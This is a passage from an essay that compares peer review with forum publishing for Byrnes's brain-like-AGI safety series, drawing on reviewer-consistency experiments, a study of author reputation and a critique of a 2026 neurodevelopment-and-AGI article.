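| Sarma and Hay | *Informatica* | Preprint in July 2016, article in 2017 | – |
| Jilk and colleagues | *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* | – | Three anonymous referees; one author later rejected the approach |
| Sarma and colleagues | SAFECOMP workshops | 9 months from preprint | Anonymous reviewers |
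| Hawkins and colleagues | *Frontiers in Neural Circuits* | Preprint in 2018, article in January 2019 | Journal reviewers and four named commenters |
| Bennett | *Frontiers in Neuroanatomy* | 129 days from submission | Two named reviewers; 12 citations by March 2026 |
| Byrnes's series | LessWrong and Alignment Forum | Immediate | Comments on drafts and posts; a page in the NeuroAI roadmap |
| Shard theory | LessWrong and Alignment Forum | Immediate | Public comments, including Miller's critique |

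### Other differences between the authors

These works differ in subject as well as outlet. Hawkins and Bennett wrote about the brain, so their reviewers did not have to decide whether AGI is dangerous or what would make it safe. Sarma and Jilk wrote about AI safety and published in computing outlets. None of these examples shows how a neuroscience journal would have treated a manuscript about both subjects.

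The papers by Sarma, Jilk and their co-authors also came out earlier, about five years before ChatGPT, when far fewer people worked on AI safety. Byrnes finished his series six months before ChatGPT's release, so it was still recent when interest in the field grew. He might have had more readers than the earlier authors for that reason alone.

Hawkins also had advantages that Byrnes lacked. He had written a popular book about intelligence in 2004, and investors paid for a team of researchers to work on his theory. Bennett had fewer resources, but he later wrote a book, *A Brief History of Intelligence*, which may have brought many of the 20,300 views. Byrnes put his effort into emails and forum posts. If one of the three gets more attention than another, it could be because of a book, the team or the emails.

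Finally, these manuscripts were all accepted, and journals have probably rejected many theories of the brain by independent researchers. All three journal theories by outsiders considered here, including one from 2026 described below, appeared with the same publisher, Frontiers. They show that an outsider could get a speculative theory into a peer-reviewed journal, but not how likely Byrnes was to succeed.

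### How often reviewers disagree

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on which reviewers a paper gets. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the conference's reviewing, divided the reviewers into two committees and had both judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the papers, or 26%.

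That is better than chance, but not by much. The conference accepted about 22.5% of papers. If each committee had picked that share by lottery, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.225 × 0.775 ≈ 35% of papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, compared with 77.5% in a lottery.

Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and the organisers estimated that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if they reran the process.

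Cortes and Lawrence later followed up on the 2014 submissions. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with citation counts after seven years. Among rejected papers that came out elsewhere, those with higher scores got more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

This is more encouraging for Byrnes than it sounds, because a busy neuroscientist mainly wants to know whether a physicist's theory is nonsense, and reviewers seem fairly good at judging that.

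A single rejection would have meant little. Suppose a sound article has a 50% chance of acceptance at each journal and the decisions are independent. An author willing to try three journals would then have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of publishing it, compared with 50% for an author who gave up after the first rejection. Real decisions are not fully independent, because the article has the same weaknesses at every journal. Each attempt also takes time.

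The reviewers' reports can be useful whatever the decision. Even a reviewer who wrongly recommends rejection may point out an experiment the author has missed. An author who wants to know whether he is wrong about the brain might gain more from the reports than from acceptance.

The NeurIPS trials involved a conference with a fixed timetable and thousands of submissions. A neuroscience journal gives authors more time to answer objections, and its editor can ask another specialist when two reviewers disagree. The journal's decisions may therefore be more consistent, but the trials did not measure that.

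### The effect of an unknown name

Byrnes, Pope and Turner would also have submitted their work without a reputation in neuroscience. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber, Sabiou Inoua and colleagues tested how much an author's reputation matters to reviewers. They used a real finance paper that team member Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written with Inoua, an early-career researcher whom few reviewers would have known.

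The team invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper for a journal and received 534 reports. The reviewers saw the same text, but some saw only Smith's name on it, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name.

| Name on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua | 65% |

The share of rejections was 17 percentage points higher when the paper carried Inoua's name than when it was anonymous, and 25 points lower when it carried Smith's. Researchers were also more willing to review the paper when the invitation named Smith. An editor might therefore have struggled to find reviewers for a manuscript by Byrnes, and those who agreed might have judged it more harshly than if a well-known neuroscientist had written it.

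This was one paper in one field, so the exact percentages will not apply to neuroscience. Bennett also got through review as an unknown. But the result supports Byrnes's reluctance to spend time on journals, because an outsider can expect to do more work for each acceptance.

Anonymous review would have helped him less than it helps most unknown authors, because his series was already online and a reviewer could have found it with a quick search. A neuroscientist co-author would probably have helped more. O'Reilly, for example, had already written about AGI safety with people outside his field.

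Readers presumably favour familiar names on LessWrong too. There, however, Byrnes was well known, so the same bias would have worked in his favour.

### What reviewers allowed in a 2026 article

Reviewers can also be too lenient. In October 2026 *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* published *Neurodevelopment as blueprint*, by Nan Chen, an independent researcher in Chengdu. Chen (2026) argues that an AGI may have to develop in roughly the same order as a child, learning about the physical world before the social one. Chen matches ten parts of a proposed AGI design with features of the developing brain. For instance, a fixed layer of quick reactions corresponds to the brainstem, and a store of old training data to the hippocampus replaying memories during sleep.

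Chen is careful in many places. He or she presents the match as a hypothesis, admits that it may be only an analogy, and warns that the neuroscience papers cited in the main table do not directly support the claims about AGI. Chen also says that an AGI that reached human-level reasoning without following the proposed order would refute the theory, but concedes that nobody can test this yet because no such AGI exists.

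As a more practical test, Chen suggests checking whether an agent trained only on language can match the social reasoning of one that learned about the physical world first. Reviewers could have asked whether existing language models, which learn mostly from text, already provide some of the evidence.

The reviewers left bolder statements in place, including the promise of "biological validation" in the title and the proposal in the conclusion that intelligence in any physical universe "appears to follow this developmental law". The article examines only human development in detail, so it cannot support such a law.

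One of the experiments has a similar problem. Chen trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, trained it again under stronger gravity and on slippery ground, and then retested it on the original task. The robot reached 93%, 102% and 83% of its original score with three methods designed to prevent forgetting, and 114% without any of them.

Chen points out that the original scores varied too much for a reliable comparison, and reports that an unprotected robot kept only 72% in a separate run. The article still concludes that all three methods "effectively prevented catastrophic forgetting", although in the main run even the unprotected robot showed no forgetting by the final test.

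Some plain mistakes also got through:

- **Neuroscience.** Chen cites a 1994 paper by Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton for the discovery that rats replay memories during REM sleep. Wilson and McNaughton recorded the rats in slow-wave sleep, a different stage.
- **Statistics.** Chen takes a negative R², a measure of how well a model predicts data, as a sign of negative correlation. It means that the model predicts worse than someone who always guesses the average.
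- **AI.** Chen writes that a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has to finish all its reasoning in one pass. By 2026 language models routinely worked through problems in many written steps.

A neuroscientist familiar with memory research would probably have caught the first mistake. A robotics journal has less reason to choose such a reviewer, just as *Informatica* had less reason to choose a biologist. If Byrnes had sent his whole theory to an AI journal, the journal might have accepted it without anyone checking the part he most wanted neuroscientists to check.

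### Dividing a long theory into articles

No ordinary journal would have accepted the 225 pages of Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* as a single article. The neuroscience is mainly in chapters 2 to 7, which would be about 90 pages if all 15 chapters were equally long. The article by Jilk and colleagues is 15 pages long. At that length, ignoring differences in page size, the neuroscience would fill six articles and the whole series 15.

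Hawkins and his colleagues built up their theory in a series of articles, each with its own claim. In 2016 they published an article on how neurons could learn sequences. In 2017 they explained how columns in the neocortex could learn the structure of objects, and in 2019 they extended this to the whole neocortex. The later articles used the earlier ones as premises.

Bennett divided his theory by type of evidence. A 2021 article in *Frontiers in Psychology* gives 13 hypotheses about which abilities appeared at which stage of evolution. *Five Breakthroughs* connects such abilities to changes in the brain. Bennett (2024) combined the two in slides that grade the evidence as strong, good but not conclusive, or preliminary and still controversial. Byrnes could grade his claims similarly to show neuroscientists which ones he considers well established.

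Byrnes might sensibly split his theory into separate articles, the first on learning from scratch, the second on thought assessors, and the third on social instincts, which he explains in chapter 13, well after the main neuroscience chapters. The consequences for AGI would go to an AI journal.

The theory would lose some of its support in a journal article. One article has room for only a few of the many facts that convinced Byrnes of learning from scratch, so reviewers would see individual pieces of evidence, some of them weak, without the broad pattern.

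The order of publication would also be a problem. A reviewer who rejected learning from scratch would have little reason to accept an article on thought assessors, which assumes it. If Byrnes waited for each article to appear before submitting the next, three articles would take 387 days at Bennett's pace of 129 days each, even if the first journal he tried accepted every one. He could submit them all at once, but he would have to repeat and defend the same background in each.

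Neuroscientists who read only the article on thought assessors might never learn what it has to do with AI. Byrnes would lose a chance to recruit them to his project, though some might take the neuroscience more seriously if it weren't tied to AI.

Separate articles would have shown readers which of Byrnes's claims had passed review, and some of those claims could be true even if others were false. If experiments showed that the cerebellum does not learn from scratch, the cortex still might. The brain could also have a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem without having thought assessors.

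Byrnes would not have had to give up the long version either. Bennett published his articles first and then told the whole story in a book. Byrnes could do the reverse, keeping the series as the full account and taking one or two articles from it.

Pope and Turner had much less material to divide into papers. Their central post makes three assumptions about the brain and gives one account of how reward produces values, so it could fit into a single theoretical article. They would have had to say more about anatomy and earlier theories of learning, and a neuroscience editor would probably have wanted much less about AI.
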